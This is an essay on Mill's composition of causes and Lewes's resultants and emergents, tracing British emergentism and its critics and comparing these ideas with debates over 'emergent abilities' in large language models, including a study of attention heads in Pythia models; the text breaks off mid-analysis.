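# Mill and Lewes on emergent and resultant effects, and the "emergent abilities" of language models

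## Mill on causes whose effects add up and causes whose effects do not

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill asked, about chemistry and living bodies, whether the outcome of many parts or causes acting together is the sum of what each would have done alone. AI researchers now ask a similar question about large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers make such a model larger by giving it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more text to learn from or more computation during training, and the question is whether these additions bring only more of the same ability.

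Mill's *A System of Logic* is about evidence, including how people infer laws of nature from observations and use those laws to make predictions. Mill held that the effects of some causes add up when the causes act together, while the effects of others do not. Scientists can calculate the combined effect in advance if the effects add up, but otherwise they have to find it by experiment.

### Forces that push together

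In *Of the Composition of Causes*, the sixth chapter of Book III, Mill starts with two agents that jointly produce an effect, where each alone would have produced a different one. We can often predict the joint effect from the separate effects, but only if the law that describes each cause acting alone also describes its share of the joint effect.

In mechanics, the effects of separate forces add up. If one force drives a body north while another drives it east, then in a given time the body travels exactly as far in each direction as the force in that direction would have carried it alone. It ends up where it would have arrived if the forces had acted one after the other. Physicists called this the composition of forces, and Mill adapted the term. His *composition of causes* is the principle that the joint effect of several causes equals the sum of their separate effects.

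A joint effect can be the sum of the separate effects on one measure and not on another. If the first force carries the body 3 units north and the second carries it 4 units east, the body finishes √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from its starting point, by Pythagoras's theorem. The composition of causes still holds, because displacements, which include direction, add up even though distances from the start do not. An observer who recorded only distance would expect 3 + 4 = 7 units, find 2 missing, and might look for an interaction between the forces that does not exist.

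Mill always wrote of addition, but the philosopher Olivier Sartenaer thinks Mill's idea does not depend on it. His *Humeanism, Best System Laws, and Emergence* (2019) allows any rule of combination, as long as the effects combine by the same rule as the causes.

Mill used the word "sum" broadly enough to include opposed effects. For example, the gases from burning gunpowder drive a bullet up while gravity pulls it down, and a stream fills a reservoir at one end while a drain empties it at the other. Subtraction is the addition of a negative quantity, so the composition of causes also applies to these cases. Mill held that even when two causes cancel exactly, each has had its full effect.

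### Water, living bodies and heteropathic laws

Mill took his examples of causes whose effects do not add up from chemistry. Hydrogen and oxygen combine into water, in which he could find no trace of the properties of either gas. Sugar of lead does not taste like a mixture of acetic acid and lead. The colour of green vitriol is not a blend of the colours of its ingredients (Mill named them as sulphuric acid and copper, though green vitriol is a salt of iron). Two liquids, mixed in the right proportions, can turn at once into a solid instead of a larger amount of liquid. Most of the regularities that the ingredients followed separately stop when they combine, and chemists could not predict the result of a new combination without trying it. This, Mill thought, was why mechanics was a deductive science in his day and chemistry was not.

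Mill thought the point held even more strongly for living bodies. Their parts consist of ordinary matter, but in his view the separate actions of those parts never add up to the action of the living body. The tongue, for example, consists of gelatine, fibrin and similar substances. Mill argued that no one could predict from knowing about those substances that a tongue can taste, unless gelatine or fibrin could taste too, because a conclusion cannot contain an elementary fact that was missing from the premises.

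Mill suggested the word *heteropathic* for the laws that appear in such cases. A heteropathic law applies to causes acting together and is not a combination of the laws they follow separately. In 1875 George Henry Lewes called the corresponding effects "emergent", the term still used today.

Modern accounts often pair "heteropathic" with "homopathic", which describes causes whose effects add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* and the rewritten entry both attribute "homopathic" to Mill, and Sartenaer puts it in quotation marks as if it were Mill's. But the word doesn't appear in chapter VI of Mill's *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, or in chapter X, where he returned to the subject. The table of contents of the eighth edition lists the two modes of joint action as "the mechanical and the chemical". Commentators seem to have coined "homopathic"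 to match "heteropathic".

Mill qualified the distinction in several ways. He considered the composition of causes the general rule and its breach "special and exceptional". Every object follows the rule in some respects. Water may share no visible property with its two gases, but it weighs exactly what they weighed, and the same is true of a plant or an animal. The parts of a living body also go on obeying mechanical and chemical laws, except where the laws of life counteract them. The older Stanford entry takes this to mean that the new laws supplement the old ones without supplanting them. That is somewhat milder than Mill's own statement that new laws may supersede one portion of the old laws while coexisting with another.

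Heteropathic laws can also compound with one another. When a combination gives rise to a new law, its products may carry that law unchanged into larger combinations, where their effects add up again despite the earlier breach of the rule.

### Could chemistry still become deductive?

For this reason, Mill saw no reason to give up hope of making chemistry and physiology deductive sciences. Yet at almost the same point he said that no one could ever deduce the laws of life from "the mere laws of the ingredients". Are the two statements consistent?

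They are, if "mere" is taken strictly. Mill proposed to add premises to the deduction. One way is to learn by experiment the laws that begin to hold in fairly simple combinations, and then calculate the complicated cases from those. The "prodigiously complex Facts of Life" might all follow from a few comparatively simple laws of life, even though nobody could deduce those laws from chemistry. Sartenaer reads Mill as adding each heteropathic law to the finished system of science as another axiom, alongside the axioms of physics. The whole system is deductive, but it has more axioms than a reductionist would like.

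Mill's other, bolder suggestion was that there may be "laws of the generation of laws", fixed relations between the properties of a compound and those of its elements. He could already cite partial examples. John Dalton's law of definite proportions gave the quantities in which elements combine. Claude-Louis Berthollet had found that two soluble salts decompose each other whenever their ingredients can form an insoluble compound. Substances that share certain peculiarities of composition form crystals of the same shape. With enough such relations, a chemist could predict what kind of compound a new combination would give before anybody had made it.

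This second suggestion is harder to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, because if a chemist can foresee the properties of water, it is less clear what was so new about them. Mill had allowed for this possibility by saying that chemists could not foresee such results "at least in the present state of our knowledge". He used "never" for a different claim, that the properties of the compound will never be the *sum* of the properties of its elements and will never follow from the elements' separate laws alone. That claim can hold even if chemists learn to foresee the properties of water, but its strength depends on what counts as a law of an element. If the way oxygen behaves towards hydrogen is one of the laws of oxygen, then much of the chemistry of water does follow from the laws of its elements. Mill excluded such facts by counting only the laws that each element follows when it is separate.

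Printings of Mill's *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* differ on how hopeful he was about chemistry becoming deductive. In a New York printing of 1859, he writes that chemical and physiological truths "may probably be deducible" from the laws of simple combinations, and that chemistry "is destined one day" to become deductive. The third London edition, of 1851, has "may possibly be deducible" and "perhaps destined one day", and Sartenaer quotes the cautious wording from an 1884 printing. The New York text probably descends from a version older than 1851, so its more confident wording would be closer to what Mill published in 1843. In the 1851 preface, Mill announced no change of opinion on any matter of importance and said that he had made minor corrections, mostly without pointing them out.

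The core of the chapter is the same across editions. The definition of the composition of causes and the sentence on living bodies that still obey mechanical and chemical laws are word for word the same in 1851 and 1859. The older Stanford entry quotes the sentence on living bodies from page 431 of the 1843 edition.

Chemistry has since moved in the direction Mill hoped for. McLaughlin (1992) points out in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism* that nobody in Mill's lifetime had a remotely plausible explanation of why some elements bond with others. Quantum mechanics supplied one in the later 1920s, in terms of electrons and the electrical forces on them. On that account, hydrogen and oxygen form water without any new basic law. Mill was still right that the properties of water are not the sum of the properties of the two gases, but water, his best example, no longer supports his explanation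 that the old laws cease and others take their place.

### How to investigate each kind of effect

One might expect effects that add to be the easy ones to study. Mill, in *A System of Logic*, chapter X, argued the reverse.

A heteropathic effect is easier to notice and study than to trace to its causes. Water is plainly different from hydrogen and oxygen, and a chemist can find its properties by experiment as readily as those of any other substance. But no study of the two gases apart would have shown that they make water. Chemists can often find the causes of such an effect because many compounds can be turned back into the substances that formed them. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier heated mercury in a closed vessel of air and got a red powder, and the air that was left would no longer support a flame. When he heated the powder more strongly, it turned back into mercury and gave off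 a gas that did support one. Weight is also a clue, because a compound weighs as much as its ingredients together. Mill thought that people say hydrogen and oxygen are still *in* the water only because the weights add up, and that without this regularity they would have seen one thing turn into another and never arrived at the idea of composition.

In psychology, Mill believed, several simple feelings can fuse into a complex passion that resembles none of them. Nobody can break the passion down to find which feelings produced it, so the psychologist has to study the simple feelings and try out their combinations.

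Effects that add up are harder to trace because some cancel and others merge into a total that does not show the separate contributions. Mill's example was whether mercury cures a given disease. Recovery depends on many influences at once. Some patients who take mercury will die and some who do not take it will recover, so counting cases yields little. A direct trial does not help much either, since the physician cannot find two patients alike in everything but the mercury. The remaining method is deduction, which means establishing what each cause does separately and then calculating their combined effect.

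For the same reason, Mill wanted scientists to state causal laws as tendencies. An upward force of one ton does not lift a three-ton body. The force still has its whole effect, because the body now presses down with only two tons, as a scale under it would show.

### More of the same cause

The examples so far combine different kinds of cause. In the third section of chapter VI, Mill turned to increasing amounts of a single cause. Some writers had treated it as an axiom that effects are proportional to their causes. Mill considered this a special case of the composition of causes. If a force of one hundredweight drags a body up a slope, a force of two hundredweight drags up two such bodies, because the larger force contains two of the smaller.

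The axiom fails where the composition of causes fails, since more of the same cause can then change the kind of effect and not only its amount. Mill used heat as an example. He supposed that a certain quantity of heat makes a body expand, double the quantity melts it, and triple the quantity decomposes it. These effects differ in kind, so no ratio holds between them, whether one to two to three or any other.

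Whether the effects add up also depends on what is measured. Three equal quantities of heat add three equal quantities of energy to a lump of wax or metal, whatever else happens to it. The effects are therefore additive throughout when measured as energy, but not when described by what the lump has become.

### A test on Mill's reservoir

Mill offered the stream and the drain as a plain case of causes whose effects add up. If the two exactly cancel, he wrote, the result is the same as if the drain had run alone for half an hour and the stream had then run alone for as long. In a footnote he admitted leaving out that the drain slows as the water falls and the pressure drops, but he thought it evident that this made no difference to the principle.

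A simple calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose the tank starts with 100 litres. The stream adds 10 litres a minute, and a simplified drain removes water at a rate of one tenth of the current contents per minute. The drain alone would leave 100 × e^(−t/10) litres after t minutes, or about 37 litres after ten.

| What runs | Litres at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Stream alone, 10 minutes | 200 | +100 |
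| Drain alone, 10 minutes | 37 | −63 |
| Drain for 10 minutes, then stream for 10 | 137 | +37 |
| Stream for 10 minutes, then drain for 10 | 74 | −26 |
| Both together, 10 minutes | 100 | 0 |

The stream's separate effect is +100 and the drain's is about −63, which sum to +37, but their joint effect is 0. Mill's method of running the drain first also gives +37, while running the stream first gives −26, so the order matters too.

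The drain follows the same law in both cases. When it runs alone, the outflow falls from 10 litres a minute to under 4 as the tank gets emptier, and the drain removes 63 litres in all. When the stream keeps the tank at 100 litres, the drain goes on removing 10 litres a minute and takes out 100 in all. The drain therefore removes more water when the stream is running, although Mill had said that each agent produces the same amount as it would separately.

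The sum is correct if one adds rates instead of totals. At every moment the stream contributes +10 litres a minute and the drain −10. Mill came close to this method in chapter X, when he compared two joint forces to forces that act in alternate instants. Suppose the stream and the drain alternate in the same way, running for one minute at a time until each has run for ten. The result is then within about 3 litres of the true answer. With turns of one second, the error is less than a tenth of a litre.

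Mill's chapter contains two tests that he treated as one. The first is whether each cause follows the same law in combination as it does alone, and the reservoir passes it. The second is whether the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects, and the reservoir fails it if the effect is measured in total litres. The newer Stanford entry describes Mill's view of living things as a failure of "aggregativity or linearity", which is close to the second test, and many ordinary things fail that test. Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, complain that the early writers on emergence relied on examples that would make it ubiquitous, among them the properties of water and a triple dose of medicine that does not triple the pace of recovery. To show that a combination has introduced a new law, one has to state the separate laws in full, apply them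 to the combined case moment by moment, and find that they give the wrong answer.

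## Lewes's terms "resultant" and "emergent", and what became of them

George Henry Lewes, an English critic and philosopher, adopted Mill's two kinds of joint effect and renamed them "resultants" and "emergents". He defined both terms in *Resultants and Emergents*, three short sections from the second volume of his *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875). Mark Bedau and Paul Humphreys, who edited the anthology *Emergence*, date his first use of "emergent" to the first volume, published in 1874.

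For Lewes, a *resultant* is the sum of its components when they act in the same direction and their difference when they act in contrary directions. One of his examples is a planet's orbit, which combines motion along the tangent with motion towards the sun. The "sum" has to take account of direction, as it does for Mill. An *emergent* is an effect in which we cannot trace each agent's contribution. It comes from the agents together, but "in a form which does not display the agents in action".

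### Two tests in one definition

Lewes thought that resultants are traceable because their components are "homogeneous and commensurable", meaning that they are of one kind and can be measured in the same unit. Emergents arise when things of unlike kinds work together. His definition therefore contains a test of kind (whether the components are alike) and a test of traceability (whether we can trace each agent's contribution to the product). He mostly wrote as if the two tests always gave the same result.

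They do not, as one of Lewes's own examples, expansion by heat, shows. A copper rod one metre long grows by about 1.7 millimetres when its temperature rises by 100 degrees. Heat and copper are unlike things, so the expansion is an emergent by the test of kind. Yet physicists can trace the process. Heat makes the atoms vibrate more widely, and because it takes more force to push neighbouring atoms together than to pull them the same distance apart, the average gap between them grows. Lewes allowed for such cases when he wrote that we are unable to trace the process in "most" of his examples with heat.

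The tests can also disagree the other way. Mixing half a litre of water at 20 °C with half a litre at 60 °C gives a litre at 40 °C, and so does mixing half litres at 30 °C and 50 °C. The components are alike and their heat adds up, but nobody can work out the original temperatures from the mixture. Lewes's claim that every resultant is traceable holds for someone who knows the components and calculates the result from them. Mill had warned of the difficulty of working backward from the result.

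Whether components are of the same kind also depends on how one describes them. Hydrogen and oxygen are different kinds of gas, but their weights are the same kind of quantity. Lewes allowed for this too when he called the emergent unlike its components only "in so far as these are incommensurable".

### Water, until someone finds the formula

Lewes began by saying that every effect is, in a broad sense, the resultant of its components, and he insisted that water is simply hydrogen and oxygen combined. Chemists lacked only knowledge of the steps by which the gases became a liquid, and he thought a word such as "power" or "causal link" would give an illusion of filling that gap. He allowed that someone might one day express the unseen process in a mathematical formula, but "till then we must regard the water as an emergent".

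On this account, water can stop being an emergent without changing, but it would not necessarily become a resultant, since the formula need not be a sum. Lewes had no term for an effect that we can trace but that is not a sum, such as the expansion of copper, though he wrote as if his two terms covered every case.

The question mattered to Lewes because it affects how much people can learn by deduction. If all effects were resultants, he wrote, people could deduce almost everything, but because most effects are emergents, even the most plausible deduction needs experience to confirm it. In his best example, neither hydrochloric acid nor nitric acid alone changes gold, but a mixture of the two turns it into a chloride. Chemists can now trace this reaction too. The nitric acid strips electrons from a few gold atoms, and chloride from the hydrochloric acid binds those atoms before they can turn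 back into metal, which lets the reaction continue. Lewes thought it "no extravagant hope" that people would one day know how agents modify one another.

### Is every real effect an emergent?

Lewes then conceded that "the real effect is always an emergent", because we never know all the factors with absolute accuracy. This seems to undo the distinction. He reasoned that if agent A has the value x and agent B has the value y, their resultant is x + y only when no other factor interferes, and some other factor almost always does. People leave it out because it is irrelevant to their purpose or too small to disturb their approximation.

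Suppose somebody puts weights of 2 and 3 kilograms on a scale that also carries a gram of unnoticed dust, and the scale shows 5.001 kilograms. By Lewes's concession this reading is an emergent, because the person cannot trace all of it. But the reading is the sum of three weights, including the dust, so it is still a resultant by the test of kind. The concession therefore depends entirely on the test of traceability.

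If the concession stands without qualification, "emergent" no longer distinguishes water from a pair of weights. Lewes's text supports a reply, although he did not spell it out. He exempted "ideal constructions", in which every factor is defined exactly. In an astronomer's model containing only a sun and one planet, the orbit is strictly a resultant. The real orbit differs slightly because other planets pull too. We can then call a real effect a resultant if a model that adds up the listed factors predicts it within a stated margin of error. The scale's reading passes this test with a margin of two grams. In 1875 the boiling point of water failed it with any useful margin, because no model derived it even roughly from hydrogen and oxygen.

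This keeps the distinction usable, but whether an effect counts as emergent now depends on the model and the margin of error, and a wrong prediction does not show whether the calculation left out a factor or used the wrong law. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus strayed slightly from the path they had calculated from the pulls of the known bodies. In 1846 they found the missing factor, the planet Neptune, whose pull was one more term in the sum. Mercury also strayed slightly, and in 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, proposed that unseen matter near the sun was responsible. Nobody found enough of it, and in 1915 Albert Einstein accounted for the drift with a new theory of gravity.

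### Heat added to heat

Mill and Lewes both used heat as an example and listed much the same effects. Mill described what happens to one body as the heat increases, while Lewes compared the effects of heat on different substances. Heat expands one substance, melts a second, crystallizes a third and decomposes a fourth, and its effect on the nerves of the skin differs even more. Lewes explained this variety "simply" by the different thing heat acts with in each case, since heat added to heat gives only a measurable resultant.

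We can see how far the two accounts conflict by heating a one-kilogram block of ice, initially at −20 °C, in equal steps of 100 kilojoules.

| Heat supplied (kJ) | Temperature | Share melted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 °C | 0% |
| 100 | 0 °C | 17% |
| 200 | 0 °C | 47% |
| 300 | 0 °C | 77% |
| 400 | 6 °C | 100% |

Each dose adds the same amount of energy, as Lewes's rule requires. The temperature rises by 20 degrees with the first dose, does not change with the next two, and rises by 6 degrees with the fourth. By then the solid has become a liquid, as Mill's example requires. The two accounts are compatible if Lewes meant the quantity of heat and Mill meant the state of the body.

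Lewes could also have said that the fourth dose acts with a different partner from the first, because most of the ice is water by then. This would preserve his rule that new kinds of effect need new partners. But the earlier doses of heat produced the new partner, so the rule gives no reason to expect more of a single cause to produce only more of the same effect.

### Morgan, Alexander and Broad

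The word "emergent" became popular only in the early twentieth century. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan and the philosopher Samuel Alexander did most to revive it, and Alexander credited Morgan with reminding him of Lewes. Morgan remarked that everything Lewes had to say on the matter fitted into half a dozen pages, or eleven at most, and that only the word was new. McLaughlin's chapter in *Emergence* likewise treats Lewes's "emergent" as another name for Mill's heteropathic effect, which is an effect that does not follow from the laws of the separate causes.

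This fits the examples but not quite the definition. Mill expected that the properties of a compound would never be the sum of the properties of its elements, whatever chemists learned. For Lewes, water would stop being an emergent once someone found a formula for the process that forms it.

Morgan used the word in a theory of evolution in which matter, life and mind appear as successive levels. When carbon combines with sulphur, the compound has properties that neither element has, but its weight is the sum of their weights. In *Emergence*, Morgan accepted the hypothesis that emergents always come with resultants in this way, though resultants often occur alone. He described the emergent step as a turning point in the course of events and denied that it left a gap. In *Once Upon a Time in Emergentism*, Hilbert and Sartenaer (2026) argue that his doctrine differs from the view of emergence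 now standard among philosophers, above all because he held a "productive conception of time".

Morgan and Alexander also made a stronger claim than Lewes had. Lewes called an effect emergent when people could not trace how its causes produced it. Morgan held that the laws of a higher level change what happens at the levels below, which philosophers now call downward causation. Alexander wrote that the existence of emergent qualities "admits no explanation", and both men recommended accepting emergents with "natural piety", a phrase from Wordsworth.

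The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad gave the idea its most careful form in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He arranged the world in orders, from the physical through the chemical and the living to the mental. For Broad, a law that ties a property of a whole to the make-up of its parts is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from the laws of the lower orders, the arrangement of the parts, and the rules of combination that already hold in those orders. He wrote, for example, that one has to study samples of silver chloride to know its chemical properties.

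Under Broad's definition, whether an effect is emergent no longer depends on what people happen to know at a given date. Broad accepted that even resultants depend on a rule learned from experience, because the rule for adding forces does not follow from the law of each force taken separately. His definition therefore allows the deduction to use a rule of combination that already applies in simpler cases. An emergent law requires something that no simpler case has shown.

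### The critics

According to Hilbert and Sartenaer, philosophers attacked these ideas almost at once. Stephen Pepper argued in 1926 that if the parts fully determine the whole, emergence is ordinary materialism under another name, and if they do not, it is close to a dualism of matter and something else. Other critics questioned Broad's claim that one could deduce the paths of colliding billiard balls from the laws of motion, whereas nobody could know the smell of ammonia before smelling it. They saw no reason why people should be able to know the laws of motion without experience, but not the laws of chemistry. Broad's clause about simpler cases answers part of this objection, since the laws of motion hold far beyond billiard balls, but it does not specify how simple a case has to be.

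A related complaint was that emergents were everywhere if examples such as water counted, and almost nowhere if only life, mind and consciousness did. Those few remaining examples came from the very fields that scientists understood least. Lewes had already granted that emergents are everywhere when he said that every real effect is an emergent.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, in a 1948 essay that *Emergence* reprints in part, turned the dependence on knowledge into a definition. A characteristic of an object is emergent relative to a theory, a division of the object into parts, and a list of those parts' attributes if one cannot use the theory to deduce the characteristic from those attributes. The liquidity of water is emergent relative to the chemistry of 1875 because one cannot use that chemistry to deduce it from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen. With a later theory, one may be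 able to deduce it from electrons and nuclei. If the list of attributes includes the tendency of oxygen to form a liquid with hydrogen, the deduction is trivial.

They applied the same reasoning to resultants. Nobody can derive the weight of a water molecule from the weights of its atoms without a law for how weights combine. People learned by observation that the weights add up, and relativity has shown that this is not exactly true. They answered Broad's view that each substance needs its own study by pointing to the periodic table, which had let chemists predict properties of germanium before its discovery in 1886.

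Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that a claim of emergence describes how much present theories can explain, and that "natural piety" discourages research. The philosopher John Heil similarly argues in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science* that people who use the word mistake gaps in explanation for gaps in reality. This criticism fits Alexander better than Lewes, who had refused to substitute a word for the missing explanation and expected science to find one.

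Some unpredictability remains even when the theory is complete. Bedau and Humphreys give the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own present state and those of its neighbours. For some rules, the only way to find a much later state is to work through every step. Bedau calls such outcomes *weakly emergent*. They are not emergent by Hempel and Oppenheim's definition, because the deduction is long but possible, and Lewes could have traced every step.

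### Why the movement declined

McLaughlin (1992), who named the movement "British Emergentism", argues that science ended it. He finds no philosophical mistake in the doctrine. On his reconstruction, it holds that some arrangements of particles exert fundamental forces that no pair of particles exerts, which could have been true. But just after Broad's book appeared, quantum mechanics explained chemical bonds without such forces, and molecular biology later extended this kind of explanation to living things. McLaughlin says this left no evidence for the special forces.

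Hilbert and Sartenaer reply, in a preprint last revised in March 2025, that philosophers ended emergentism. Logical empiricists, who wanted a unified science and would not accept unexplainable facts, became dominant in the 1930s and treated emergence as bad metaphysics. Interest returned in the 1960s and 1970s, as logical empiricism declined. Many scientists had welcomed quantum mechanics as support for emergence. In 1926 the entomologist W. M. Wheeler listed quantum theory among the signs that emergence was gaining recognition, and in 1933 the physicist Niels Bohr called life an elementary fact that cannot be explained. Hilbert and Sartenaer also checked the two later works that McLaughlin cites for his thesis, and found that neither presents quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism.

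Hilbert and Sartenaer have better evidence than McLaughlin about what people thought at the time. They quote writers of the period, while McLaughlin relies largely on the order of events. Some of the criticism also came too early for quantum mechanics to have prompted it, such as an attack on Morgan's use of "emergent" that the journal *Mind* published in 1924.

McLaughlin's argument is stronger on why the chemical examples no longer persuade anyone, a point Hilbert and Sartenaer do not dispute. Bohr's remarks on life concern biology, so they do not affect this point. McLaughlin reads Alexander as accepting in 1920 that chemical elements would have no emergent qualities if the laws governing electrons could explain the elements' behaviour. Physicists had begun to supply that explanation before the end of the 1920s.

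## What "emergent ability" means for language models

British emergentism lost its best example when physicists explained the chemical bond. Large language models raise a similar question. Each unit of the network does simple arithmetic on numbers that engineers can read, but nobody can predict from that arithmetic alone whether a trained model will be able to add or translate.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The parameters that determine these probabilities start out random, and training adjusts them so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.5), and at a probability of 0.1 the loss is 2.30. *Training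 computation* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

The average loss falls smoothly as developers increase the parameters, the text and the computation together. Using formulas for this decline, known as *scaling laws*, developers can fit a curve to the losses of a few small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one. But performance on individual tasks changes less smoothly than the loss, according to a guide by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

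### Absent in small models, present in large ones

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The paper concludes that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. In a typical graph, the score stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above that level.

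The second part does not follow from the first. An ability could be missing from small models and still appear gradually enough to be predicted by extrapolation. Wei and colleagues do not count such cases as emergent, although their one-sentence definition would include them. CSET also objects that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, while the paper's argument relies on both.

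The evidence came from tests other researchers had already run. Most of the tests gave the model a few solved examples followed by a new problem, and let it continue the text. These are some of the model sizes at which Wei and colleagues recorded an ability as appearing. GPT-3 came from OpenAI, and LaMDA and PaLM came from Google.

| Ability | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
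| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Benefiting from chain-of-thought prompts on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Judging a word's meaning in context | PaLM | 540 billion |

The third row covers a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples include the intermediate steps, so that the model writes out its own steps before it answers. In smaller versions of LaMDA, this worked no better than examples with only the answers.

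The last row is the most instructive about prediction. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the design, in which the model predicts each token only from the text before it, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But PaLM kept the one-directional design and beat chance once Google had scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, so GPT-3's developers had been wrong to extrapolate from the failures of smaller models.

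How badly extrapolation fails also depends on which curve one extends. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives accuracies for three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. A straight line through the first two results predicts an impossible 170% for the largest model. Plots of scaling laws usually space model sizes by ratio, so that each doubling takes up the same width. A straight line through the same two results on such a plot gains about 6 points per doubling and predicts about 32%, far below the actual 80%. Two points are too few to support any forecast, but calling an ability "unpredictable by extrapolation" means little unless one specifies the curve being extended.

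An ability can count as "present" even when the model usually fails at the task. The table lists three-digit arithmetic as emerging at 13 billion parameters, though the model still got more than nine in ten additions wrong at that size.

The model sizes in the table are out of date. According to Scientific American, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion by 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a more recent model, with 32 billion parameters, that matches one nearly 90 times larger on several benchmarks because its developers selected its training data more carefully.

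Wei and colleagues expected this. They knew of 14 tasks on which PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not, and they suggested better training text as one possible reason. They denied that an ability always first appears at the same model size. "Smaller" and "larger" therefore have to refer to models built in much the same way. Whether an ability counts as emergent depends on what engineers can build at the time, much as Lewes's use of the word for water depended on what chemists could explain at the time.

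### Where the definition came from

The AI definition comes from a 2022 blog post by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, not from Mill or Lewes. Wei and colleagues adapted it and traced the idea to an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

In *More Is Different* (1972), Anderson accepted that everything obeys the laws of elementary particles, but denied that scientists who know those laws can reconstruct everything else from them. He argued that one cannot understand large aggregates by "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles", because new properties appear at each level of complexity, and understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. Like Mill, he thought that knowing the parts was not enough. Wei and colleagues also use the word "extrapolation", but they mean inferring one model's score from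 the scores of other models, whereas Anderson meant inferring the behavior of a large body from the properties of a few of its particles.

Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" for the sharp ones. Uranium is one of his sharp examples, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass. The specialization of labour is a more continuous example, since a growing population gradually frees more people from producing food. Wei and colleagues kept his general definition but looked for sharp rises, so the abilities they called emergent are closer to his phase transitions.

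Some AI researchers mention Lewes. Berti and colleagues credit him with the term but date it to 1877, at least two years too late, and they quote his remark about stages of evolution instead of his distinction between resultants and emergents. Any comparison with Mill and Lewes must therefore compare ideas, and it has to begin by identifying what combines with what.

### More of the same, or unlike parts?

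One answer is that a larger model combines more of the same things, parameters and text. This resembles Mill's example of heat, in which more of a single cause produces new kinds of effect. It does not fit Lewes's test of kind, under which adding like to like should produce only a resultant.

Even the comparison with heat is loose. Mill imagined one body growing hotter, but OpenAI trained the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 separately, so comparing them is like comparing two bodies. Training one model for longer is closer to Mill's example. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) also point out in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that scale is not a single quantity like temperature. It covers a vast number of interdependent parameters and a vast amount of interdependent text, and the second billion words differ from the first.

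Mill also required more than a new effect. In his account, the extra heat changes the body's properties generally and makes it "subject to new laws". A score on an addition test does not show what rules the network follows.

The other answer is that the ability comes from different kinds of parts inside one network. Both Mill's and Lewes's questions then make sense if someone can identify the parts and find out what each does alone and with the others. Wei and colleagues instead compared models of different sizes, which doesn't test whether effects add up or whether anyone can trace them.

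An ability could therefore meet their definition and still have an entirely additive cause. They suggest, for example, that answering factual questions from memory may take a model with enough parameters to store the facts, and storage capacity is additive. They also suggest that a reasoning problem with a certain number of successive steps may need a network with at least about that many layers. In that case, the order of the layers matters as well as their number.

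### An ability that needs two attention heads

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts. They used Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size. The runs differed in their random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting parameters.

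These parts are *attention heads*. For each token, an attention head calculates how much weight to give that token and each one before it, then passes on information from them in those proportions. A model contains many heads with the same structure, and training gives them different patterns of weights.

In one task, simple repetition, the model sees a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply the missing one. If the string ends in 8, 9 and the repeat breaks off after 8, the answer is 9. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned this. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned it and others never did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. On this task, at least, the ability was rarer and came later in small models, rather than being simply absent from them.

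In a single training run, the probability of the right token stayed very small for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Since a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, a pass mark cannot have caused this jump.

Two heads changed at the same moment. Both had spread their weight almost evenly over the earlier tokens. Afterwards one concentrated on the token just before the current one, and the other on the token to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues found that the task needs both heads. Earlier work on such circuits suggests that the first head may mark each token with the one before it. The first 9 would then carry the mark "came after 8", and when the model reached the final 8, the second head could find that mark and copy the 9. This would explain why both heads are needed, since the second relies on the first head's marks and nothing else uses them.

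To test whether these patterns cause the ability or merely accompany it, Baherwani and colleagues took the last saved copy from before the jump and made individual heads use the attention patterns of the copy from just after it, leaving everything else unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much each replacement raised the probability of the right token, then replaced the patterns in up to 16 heads at once. This recovered most of the improvement, and the effect grew with the number of heads changed.

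Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 when both heads work and practically 0 when either is missing. The joint effect is then about 0.9, which is not the sum of the heads' separate effects. If we measure each head's effect by what it contributes alone, the sum is about 0. If we instead measure it by how much probability the model loses without that head, each effect is about 0.9 and the sum is about 1.8.

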